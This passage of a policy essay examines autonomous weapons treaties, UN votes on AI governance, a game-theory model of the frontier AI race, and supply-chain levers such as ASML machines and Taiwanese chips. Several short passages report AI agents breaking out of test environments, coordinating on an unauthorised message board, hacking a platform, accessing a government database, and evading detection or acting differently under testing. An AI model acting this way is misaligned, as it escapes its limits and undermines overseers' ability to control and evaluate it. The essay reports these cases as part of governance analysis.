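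The UN panel on Libya did not settle whether the Kargu-2 had selected targets on its own, even with access to documents and wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. Finding such a computer in a wreck would not prove that the drone had selected its own target on its last flight, and Russia could always answer that an operator had approved the strike. There is no reliable public count of attacks in which a machine chose the target, in Ukraine or anywhere else.

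Circumstantial evidence can help show whether a person approved an attack. If a drone with no radio receiver flies for an hour and then attacks a moving truck, an operator is very unlikely to have approved that target. If a crew of five launches a hundred drones that all strike within a minute, that also suggests the crew did not approve each target. Manufacturers also advertise autonomous functions to buyers, and soldiers talk to journalists. Such evidence would probably expose a regular practice, but seldom a single violation.

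Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a more formal method in 2013. For each attack, the weapon's control system would save the sensor images and the operator's command. The state would use this record to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit the hash with the treaty organisation at once. If another government later questioned the attack, the state would hand over that one record, and the organisation would check it against the hash. This would protect military secrets about every other attack. The hash would show whether anyone had changed the record afterwards, but not whether the record was accurate when it was made. A state outside the treaty would keep no records.

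Supporters can fairly say that the mine and cluster munition bans work among their members without inspectors, but those bans relied on journalists and deminers who could recognise a forbidden object on sight. With autonomous weapons, illegal production and sales would be easier to notice than illegal use, because contracts, trade fairs and test videos leave public traces. A treaty that relied on stigma would therefore work better if it banned making and transferring weapons with certain functions, rather than only certain uses of them. Even then, a software update could add a banned function after delivery.

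### What condemnation would cost producers

Most of the governments that gave up mines already doubted their value. The value of autonomy, however, has been rising, because electronic jamming defeats many remotely piloted drones before they reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that letting a drone guide itself through the final approach could raise its hit rate from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. At those rates, an army would need roughly five remotely piloted drones to hit as many targets as one self-guided drone. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, told the Guardian that his country strove "for full autonomy".

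Other large producers are planning for the same future, though more slowly than their announcements suggest. The United States began its Replicator programme in 2023, aiming to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, but Project Ploughshares cites reports that put deliveries in the hundreds. China has developed a carrier aircraft, the Jiu Tian, meant to release 100 smaller drones. Most of the evidence concerns drones that navigate, track and strike by themselves after a person has picked the target. That leaves some room for a rule, because armies do not yet depend on machines that pick targets alone.

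Campaigners also lack the kind of witnesses whose testimony drove the earlier bans. Somebody who survives a drone strike usually cannot tell whether an operator or an algorithm chose the target, and the difference may not matter much to them. A campaign against autonomous weapons therefore has to rely on an argument about principle instead of pointing to injuries, as the earlier campaigns could.

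Supporters often answer that the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers worked without victims to campaign around, and Scharre also counts it as a success. But armies had little need to blind soldiers permanently because they had other ways to disable them, and the protocol still allowed lasers for range-finding and guidance. Among autonomous weapons, the better analogy is again the narrow category of machines that hunt individual people.

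Condemnation would also have little effect on some users. Armed groups have used drones in at least nine African countries, and they do not answer to allies or voters. *Real-Time Visual Intelligence on Low-Cost UAVs* (Ungureanu and Spînu, 2026) describes a system that can recognise faces and follow a person using only a DJI Tello, a toy-sized consumer drone, and a computer that processes its video. The system is intended as a personal assistant and carries no weapon. But a treaty cannot ban its components without banning a large part of civilian robotics, so rules on supply would slow armed groups only where they need military-grade systems.

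### A strong treaty or a text producers accept

The argument for a weaker text is that it would cover the weapons that exist. *Warfare* (2026) concludes that some states' continued refusal is a reason to prefer reasonable limits on use over pre-emptive bans. If Russia, China and the United States observed even modest limits on the area and duration of a search, those limits would cover far more drones than a full prohibition among states that have none.

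That argument assumes that producers would accept and keep such limits, but recent voluntary agreements give little support to this. The REAIM summits have produced three texts. The United States and China both endorsed the first, a general call to action issued in The Hague in 2023. The United States supported the second, the "blueprint for action" from the 2024 Seoul summit, but China did not. The third, from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. It affirmed human oversight, called for risk assessments and robust testing, and committed governments to be open about how they make decisions with AI in conflicts. Neither the United States nor China signed it, and Tsagas has little doubt that this made other governments more hesitant.

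A separate American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, has more than 60 endorsements, but Project Ploughshares sees no sign that the present American administration intends to support it. Support for the voluntary texts thus fell as their demands became more specific, and the United States abandoned them without giving the notice that leaving a treaty would require.

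Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each country would prefer limits on all to limits on none, but each is militarily better off without limits of its own, whatever its rival does, so both end up unrestricted. A promise does not change those incentives, but reciprocity can. States rely on it because no outside authority enforces arms control. A country that breaks an agreement can expect others to build the weapon too. Reciprocity works only if the others can detect the breach, so the problem of verification weakens both voluntary texts and treaties.

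The dilemma is much weaker for states that do not expect to fight a well-armed neighbour. A treaty among them could be stable, and it could include the ban on manufacture and transfer that the experts deleted in September 2026. It would mainly affect future buyers, by committing them before they have anything to give up.

The two kinds of text can coexist, and mines are the best example. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines binds the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which joined the total ban. Human Rights Watch considers the ban much more successful. Still, the protocol puts some limits on these six armies, although Russia's conduct in Ukraine shows how weakly such limits can restrain an army.

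The order in which states negotiate the texts may matter. With mines, the consensus text came first, and both it and the stronger treaty exist. With cluster munitions, the strong treaty came first and the CCW text failed, so the largest owners have no specific rules. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that states that open outside talks before 2028 should see the experts' text before deciding whether to oppose it. Governments that reject a weak text for fear of legitimising the weapons should have a reason to think the producers would otherwise accept something better.

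Premise 6 therefore holds for the treaty's members and their purchases. Neither a stand-alone treaty nor a voluntary declaration looks likely to change much for Russia, China and the United States in the next few years.

### What importing states could do by themselves

Importing states can ban autonomous weapons by national law without waiting for a treaty. Such a law could forbid acquiring or transferring the weapons or helping others use them, as the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines by national law in 1995, two years before the mine treaty.

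#### Conditions on purchases

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires more than 170 states to check, before they acquire a new weapon, whether its use would break international law. A buyer applying this duty strictly could ask for test results from conditions like those where it would use the weapon, require a switch that prevents attacks without an operator's approval, demand a record of each engagement, and forbid the supplier to change the targeting software without a new review. If several buyers used the same contract clauses, it would be cheaper for a company to build one compliant version than a different one for each customer.

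Suppliers would resist. Türkiye's objection in Geneva to sharing source code or training data is an early sign. Some suppliers, though, depend heavily on foreign sales. Baykar, Türkiye's best-known drone maker, says exports brought in about 90 percent of its revenue in 2024. Israel exported a record $14.8 billion of arms that year, more than half of it to Europe. But the United States, China and Russia buy most of their own weapons, so foreign customers would have far less influence on what those three deploy.

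The most influential buyers are not the ones asking for a treaty. Israel has sold the Harpy or its successor, the Harop, to Azerbaijan, China, India, South Korea and Türkiye, among others. India, South Korea and Türkiye oppose a treaty, and China supports one only on narrow conditions. European governments are large customers, but they are rearming against Russia and may value quick delivery over a strict contract. Purchasing conditions would probably work best for police and border equipment, which is less urgent and easier to buy from another supplier.

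#### Rules on transfer

A country that imports drones can refuse to pass them on and require licenses for exports of the components it makes. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty must already refuse arms exports where there is an overriding risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. They could agree to treat the ability to attack people without an operator's approval as a factor that raises this risk. This would require only common guidance for licensing officials, not a new treaty. It would do little about consumer drones, which the treaty does not cover.

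#### Allied operations from their soil

Host countries can limit what allies do from bases on their territory, as Britain and Norway did when the United States removed its cluster munitions from the two countries. A host could bar an ally from storing or launching autonomous weapons that target people. Enforcement would be harder than with cluster bombs, since the host would have to learn which software the ally's drones were running. It would have to rely on the ally's word or on access that allies rarely give.

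A state that imposes such limits can lose an ally's protection. New Zealand closed its ports in the 1980s to ships that were nuclear-powered or might carry nuclear weapons, and the United States suspended its security commitment in response. The limits can also fail to stop an operation. France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their airspace on the way to Libya in 1986, but the bombers took a longer route around them and carried out the attack.

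Courts have been cautious as well. Two Yemenis whose relatives died in an American drone strike asked Germany's Constitutional Court to make the government act against the use of the Ramstein air base, which relays data for such flights. In July 2025 the court held that Germany can in principle have a duty to protect people abroad from violations of humanitarian law, if there is a sufficient link to Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations, but found that the case did not meet this standard. A national law or a treaty forbidding assistance with autonomous attacks would give later claimants a clearer rule to rely on and an ally's lawyers a reason to ask what the base was being used for.

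## Whether UN majorities could slow the race to build frontier AI

A few companies, chiefly in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable AI models, and each government wants its own companies to win. All of them speed up partly because they expect the others to. President Trump speaks of a "race" for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the Arms Control Association connects this outlook with American votes against UN texts on military AI. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2024) noted that leaders of great powers often equate progress in AI with arms racing and reason that a power that falls behind will soon lose its status. A developer in this race may believe a slower pace would be safer for everyone but still refuse to slow down alone.

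### How much condemnation would have to cost

The payoffs in the table are invented to illustrate the problem. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first, then developer B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The Dutch defence minister saw this prisoner's dilemma in military AI.

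Suppose other countries condemn any developer that races, which lowers its payoff by *c*. Racing then yields 4 − *c* if the other developer holds back and 2 − *c* if it also races. Holding back becomes the better choice only if *c* is more than 1. If *c* is 0.8, both developers still race and get 1.2 each, so weak condemnation makes them worse off without slowing them down.

Condemnation that hurts only one side can leave that side worse off. If it lowers A's payoff from racing by 1.5 and doesn't affect B's, A holds back while B races, and A ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it had before. A government that expects this will resist the criticism rather than slow down. American officials can make this argument about China, where campaigners have no free press or elections to work with.

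Fear of losing control of their AI systems could also change the developers' choices. If both came to think an all-out race might end that way, they might value it at 0.5 instead of 2. Each would then do better to hold back if its rival raced, even if nobody condemned racing. But each would still prefer to be the only one racing, so this fear would not guarantee that both hold back.

The record of the weapons bans suggests that stigma has rarely been strong enough to restrain a great power, though nobody has measured it. It did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine once Ukraine needed them. Governments expect far more from frontier AI than from any cluster bomb, so slowing the race would take much stronger stigma than the campaigns for those bans imposed on Washington or Moscow.

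### What the General Assembly has done about civilian AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led it, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, which the United States supported, urging rich countries to help poorer ones catch up.

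Of the two texts, the American one comes closer to setting a limit. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it leaves developers free to make models as capable as they like. The Chinese text promotes capacity building in developing countries, which would add users and perhaps builders of AI. The two rivals could support each other's drafts because neither draft required either to give anything up.

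In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes their purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. The panel's 40 members summarise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments, companies and campaigners meet at the dialogue once a year, and its co-chairs write a summary that nobody votes on. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The resolution that created them gives neither the power to set rules, inspect companies or ask anyone to pause.

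Many states value the bodies for giving them a seat. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. Isabella Wilkinson of the British think tank Chatham House called the bodies' creation a symbolic triumph but expected them to be "mostly powerless" in practice, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*.

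The United States voted against even the appointment of members to the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the US objections as strong. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, and the other 74 of its 193 members abstained or did not vote.

The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and had the panel's first report to consider, according to Brookings (2026). The most ambitious plan for it, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed six outcomes, including a global framework for evaluating frontier models. Secretary-General António Guterres also stressed common baselines for frontier systems, according to a United Nations transcript. Even these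 measures would govern only how developers test a model, and perhaps when they should not release it, without slowing work on the next one. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has also proclaimed 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, on a proposal from Tajikistan, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026).

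The panel may prove the more useful body, because scientists can change what governments believe about the danger. In September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). It also described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

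### The vote on Russia's draft resolution

In November 2026 Russia put a resolution on AI to a vote in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release of 25 November summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Some Russian reports put abstentions at 42. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December.

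No reported paragraph of the Russian draft would limit the development of AI. Its 13 paragraphs left out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), and one of them provided that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of 2024 contains almost the same sentence. The Russian draft also affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development, and RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) described it as supporting the scientific panel and the dialogue.

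The number of states that voted no stood out. The fact that there was a recorded vote means little, because they are common in this committee. It voted on nine of the 12 drafts it approved the day before, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

| Draft in the Second Committee | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology for development (2025) | 174 | 2 | 1 |
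| Sand and dust storms (2026) | 179 | 3 | 1 |
| Trade and development (2026) | 134 | 3 | 47 |
| Russian draft on AI (2026) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Opponents of the draft included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay, and Ireland spoke against it on behalf of the European Union. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. Cuba supported it, arguing that developing countries need a real part in creating AI and setting its rules.

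Most of the objections concerned procedure. Ireland said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain treated the vote as proof that the text lacked consensus. The United States came closest to a substantive objection, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes.

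Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. It probably saw the draft as support for two bodies it wants to keep, and used its statement to guard against Russia reshaping them. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing and least developed countries to take part meaningfully in the second dialogue. Neither vote was about how fast companies should build AI.

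The sponsor seems to have mattered a lot. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records that the committee's vice-chair put forward the 2025 text on information technology, and a vice-chair normally submits a text that delegations have already negotiated. Russia brought its own text and presented it as a blow against the West. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the text's supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain countries and corporations, according to Aleshin's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). European governments also had little reason to help Russia look like a leader on AI eight days after the start of a conference in Geneva at which it refused to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

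The vote is therefore poor evidence of whether a majority would support limits, but it does show how easily a majority can shrink. The 79 states were 43 percent of those that took part and 58 percent of those that voted yes or no, short of the two thirds required on important questions.

### How far the comparison with weapons bans holds

#### A shared aim

Campaigners could unite African and Asian governments against mines partly because few of those governments wanted more mines. Many of the same governments want more AI. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, and more delegations raised it than climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But access to AI is the most common theme in the remarks that *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the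 UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects from eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China.

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt and backed a capacity-building fund. President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan, one of the first countries to demand a ban on autonomous weapons, said it took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

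*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, is the main attempt to assemble a coalition for control. The published list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but none from the United States or China. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They promise not to widen the gap in access.

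This coalition is much smaller than the group of 130 states that have backed binding rules on autonomous weapons, and its members are different. Australia and Estonia signed the call although both have declared against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Türkiye also signed, and its president went further the next day by asking for a UN convention on AI. Türkiye makes attack drones but no frontier models, so rules on frontier models would restrict it much less than rules on drones. Several signatories, including Australia, Canada, Ireland and Norway, opposed Russia's draft two months later, which suggests that the states most interested in controlling AI and those most interested in access to it do not yet support the same text.

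A government could sign the call without wanting a slower race. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but demanded more. He wants every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and before they release it, and to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. No government in the general debate is known to have adopted that programme.

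#### An object that a treaty could define

The definition of a mine stays the same over time, but the models that count as "frontier" change as newer ones overtake them. Lawmakers have tried to settle on a fixed definition based on the computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will in time miss models it was meant to cover.

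A treaty could instead set red lines that prohibit certain abilities or kinds of conduct, whatever the size of the model, like the narrow ban on weapons that target people. But engineers must be able to apply those lines. Developers already use AI tools in their research, so a ban on recursive self-improvement would have to specify how much help from a model is too much. The experts in Geneva needed more than ten years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, even though they were describing machines that already existed.

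#### Harm that people can see

Frontier AI has begun to cause public incidents. On 23 September, while the Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call cited such incidents as a reason for it. Responsibility is clearer in these cases than in drone strikes, because investigators could identify which company's system was responsible.

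Campaigners for limits on frontier AI still lack injured survivors like those who spoke for the earlier bans. The harm that worries most scientists, a loss of control over much more capable systems, has not happened, and a ban adopted only after it happened would come too late. Campaigners therefore have to argue from forecasts. They did the same with blinding lasers, but armies hardly needed those weapons.

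#### Benefits that states would give up

Mines have almost no civilian use, so a government that banned them had to persuade only its army. But limits on frontier AI might delay medicines, tools for schools and economic growth. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council about a newly discovered molecular machine that might be used in gene therapy. He has an interest in emphasising such results, but a health minister in a country without AI developers would want them too.

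A UN majority that agrees on a danger can still split over the benefits, as happened with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, while Britain, Belgium and others wanted to protect that research. The Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A proposal to limit all frontier AI development would probably divide states even more deeply, because the benefits are larger and more immediate.

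Supporters of limits reply that nobody has to give up existing models. Aguirre argues that companies can build controllable tools that cure diseases and advance science without racing to replace people. If that is right, states without AI developers would lose little. But Nigeria's government has no way to check the claim, and it has heard similar assurances from rich countries about other technologies.

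#### Checking compliance

Large data centres are hard to hide, but a visitor cannot see what kind of model is being trained inside. Mines are easier to inspect for because anyone who finds one can recognise it. Enforcing a limit on what models can do requires testing the models themselves, on company premises and preferably before release. Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. A model might therefore behave differently during a test, a problem that inspectors of weapons stocks did not face.

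Few governments have staff who could do such tests. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call want countries in all regions to have access to trusted evaluation, and Amodei proposed that states build systems for assessing what frontier models can do. Until that happens, most of the Assembly would depend on the companies, or on the American, British and Chinese governments, to learn whether anyone was breaking the rules. Independent checks seem far off, given Zambia's complaint that poor countries cannot afford to attend the dialogue.

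### A coalition or an agreement between two governments

The best-known proposal for a wider agreement is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the Assembly's session in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations supported it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or computing's Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 (The Jakarta Post, 2025). Governments had not done so by early December 2026.

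The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a reasonable answer to the objection that states want different things from AI. It asked only for "clear and verifiable red lines" against risks that nobody could accept, such as engineered pandemics, and proposed to build on existing frameworks and companies' existing promises. A government can want cheap access to AI and still oppose systems that help someone design a pathogen. According to the call's press release, the signatories included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support is useful to the call in the way that retired generals' support was useful to the campaign against mines.

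There is some evidence that a coalition can grow. According to Axios (2025), policymakers from Finland and Singapore discussed red lines at AI Safety Connect, a meeting held beside the Assembly in September 2025, and no American official spoke. A year later the leaders of both countries signed the call for control. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, in Paris, Finland and other governments joined some of the largest AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

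The pledge falls short of the mandatory testing that the leaders had requested in September, and it covers measures the companies had said they wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Security Council for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents. Amodei had suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A 1972 treaty already bans those weapons, so governments would give up little by agreeing to it. As in the CCW, producers agreed to terms they could accept anyway. In the table's terms, nobody has yet gotten a developer to switch from racing to holding back.

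Sceptics think that only Washington and Beijing can slow the race. Semafor compared the appeals of AI experts to screaming into the void and thought it unlikely that the United States and China would stop their "full-steam-ahead approaches". The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) doubted for the same reason that the call for control could be truly effective. The argument is strong because nearly all frontier developers are subject to one of these two governments. An agreement between them would cover most of the race, while a treaty among 150 other states would cover almost none of it. A US-Chinese agreement would also meet Scharre's condition that only a few states need to cooperate.

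The United States and China disagree about the purpose of such talks. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China presents itself as a friend of the UN and a supporter of developing countries' access to AI, a position that commits it to little while the United States refuses global governance. The two have made a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation considers this one of three levels at which states now cooperate, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal bodies. Sharing information about accidents is a usual first step between rivals, since both gain from it even if they keep racing.

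The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how a UN majority and two producer states might work together. Ireland, which had no nuclear programme, proposed in 1958 that states stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Assembly adopted its resolution unanimously in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the treaty themselves, because each wanted to keep the weapons from other countries. Non-nuclear states won a right to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. This bargain would attract governments that want access to AI, but it is also what Pakistan means by gatekeeping. The treaty, open for signature since 1968, forbids almost all its members to build nuclear weapons but obliges the five recognised nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith about their own.

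## What states without frontier AI control that its builders need

A vote shows the builders of frontier AI what other governments want. A material lever is a good, a site or a market that the builders need and another state can withhold, which can make refusal more damaging even for a government that ignores criticism. Its strength depends on how few states hold it, how long the builders would take to replace it, and whether the holder could withstand retaliation. The replacement times in the table are rough judgements.

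| Lever | Main holders | Concentration | Time to replace | Use against a frontier builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and materials | Netherlands, Japan | One company makes the most advanced machines | Many years | Against China, at American urging |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | One company makes most of them | Several years | Against China, mostly under American rules |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Two of the three main makers are Korean | Several years | Against China, under American rules |
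| Sites, power and capital | Gulf states, Norway and many others | Low | Months to a few years | None known |
| Minerals | China, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kazakhstan | High for a few minerals | Years | By China against the United States |
| Market access | European Union and other large markets | Low | Not replaceable, but companies can forgo small markets | By Italy in 2023 |

### Machines and materials

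The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. The best chips American developers use are all made with these machines. ASML began work on the technology in the 1990s, and chipmakers first used it in mass production around 2019, so a competitor would probably need many years, even with a working example to copy.

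The Netherlands has withheld these machines from China because the United States asked it to. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* describes meetings between American and Dutch defence officials in late 2018 and January 2019. The Dutch prime minister then let the export licence lapse before ASML had shipped any EUV machines to China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States on wider limits, DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. That September the Dutch began to require licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American controls dragged both countries into this competition.

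Using the same lever against the United States would be much harder. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the US government claims authority over exports of foreign machines that contain American technology. It used that claim in October 2023 to control exports of two mid-range ASML models. The Dutch government took back control of those exports only in September 2024, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

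Withholding maintenance may give leverage sooner than withholding sales. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States presumably need that maintenance too.

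Japan's leverage comes from supplying many chipmaking materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and that losing one input can stop production far downstream. Japanese companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography needs. Withholding an input, however, gives every customer a reason to find alternatives. Japan has used its leverage once, in July 2019, when it tightened export licensing on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers relied on, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. The factories kept running, the Korean companies found other suppliers and encouraged domestic ones, and Japan lifted the curbs in 2023.

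### Advanced chips and memory

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single factory often costs more than ten billion dollars, according to the Atlas Institute (2025). TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's leverage weakens a little each year. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but the third maker, Micron, is American.

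Taiwan has already used its control over chip exports. In June 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC, two companies at the centre of China's effort to make its own AI chips. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had ordered Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, and suspended the measure within days when South Africa agreed to talk. South Africa could not retaliate much, but the United States sells Taiwan most of its weapons, so a Taiwanese government that cut off American AI companies would endanger the island's defence.

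The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are vulnerable in another way, because they run large factories in China and need American permission to bring in tools. Washington gave them an indefinite waiver in 2023 but later replaced it with yearly approvals. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of states placed between the United States and China, cites the 2023 waiver in its references.

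### Sites, power and capital

Many countries have land and electricity, so builders can usually choose another host. According to the research group Epoch AI, every data centre that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 is in the United States.

The Gulf states have more to offer than most hosts because they combine cheap energy with state investment funds. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI, according to Chatham House. Its investment company MGX was also among Stargate's first backers. But the UAE sought access through the partnership, and is not known to have asked for any limit on what the data centres train.

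Norway, which launched the call for control of frontier AI with Finland, has money and electricity. Its state pension fund owns shares in nearly all the large American technology companies. The fund's exclusion of the cluster-bomb maker Textron had little effect, and excluding Microsoft or Nvidia would probably have even less. In November 2025 Norway's parliament paused the fund's ethical exclusions after the finance minister warned that they might force it to sell shares in American technology giants, which the government worried would damage the fund.

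### Minerals

The clearest example of a state successfully using its control over a supply is China, which itself builds frontier AI. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon had to stop production lines. By July the United States had lifted its ban on selling chip-design software to China. The licensing rule worked because the shortage was immediate and China could absorb the American response.

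Smaller producers lack that second advantage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later introduced quotas, but it did so to raise the price. Most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, so a shortage would barely slow AI companies. Kazakhstan, a potential source of several critical minerals, has so far used its position to attract investment from both sides.

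### Access to large markets

Market access is the only lever on the list that many treaty supporters share. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Italy got a frontier developer to change its conduct, but the changes did not affect the model's abilities or the pace of development.

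It is disputed whether a market can change the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sets out both positions. One is that a company can train a single model for the world and, at little cost, supply fuller documents only to customers in the European Union. The other is that developers that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model as a whole and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. The second argument is more convincing for testing before release than for a limit on capability, since a company could keep a model that breached the limit out of Europe and use it at home.

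Outside the EU, states that host no frontier developer have little legal leverage over developers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were binding. Only the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models can act on the results.

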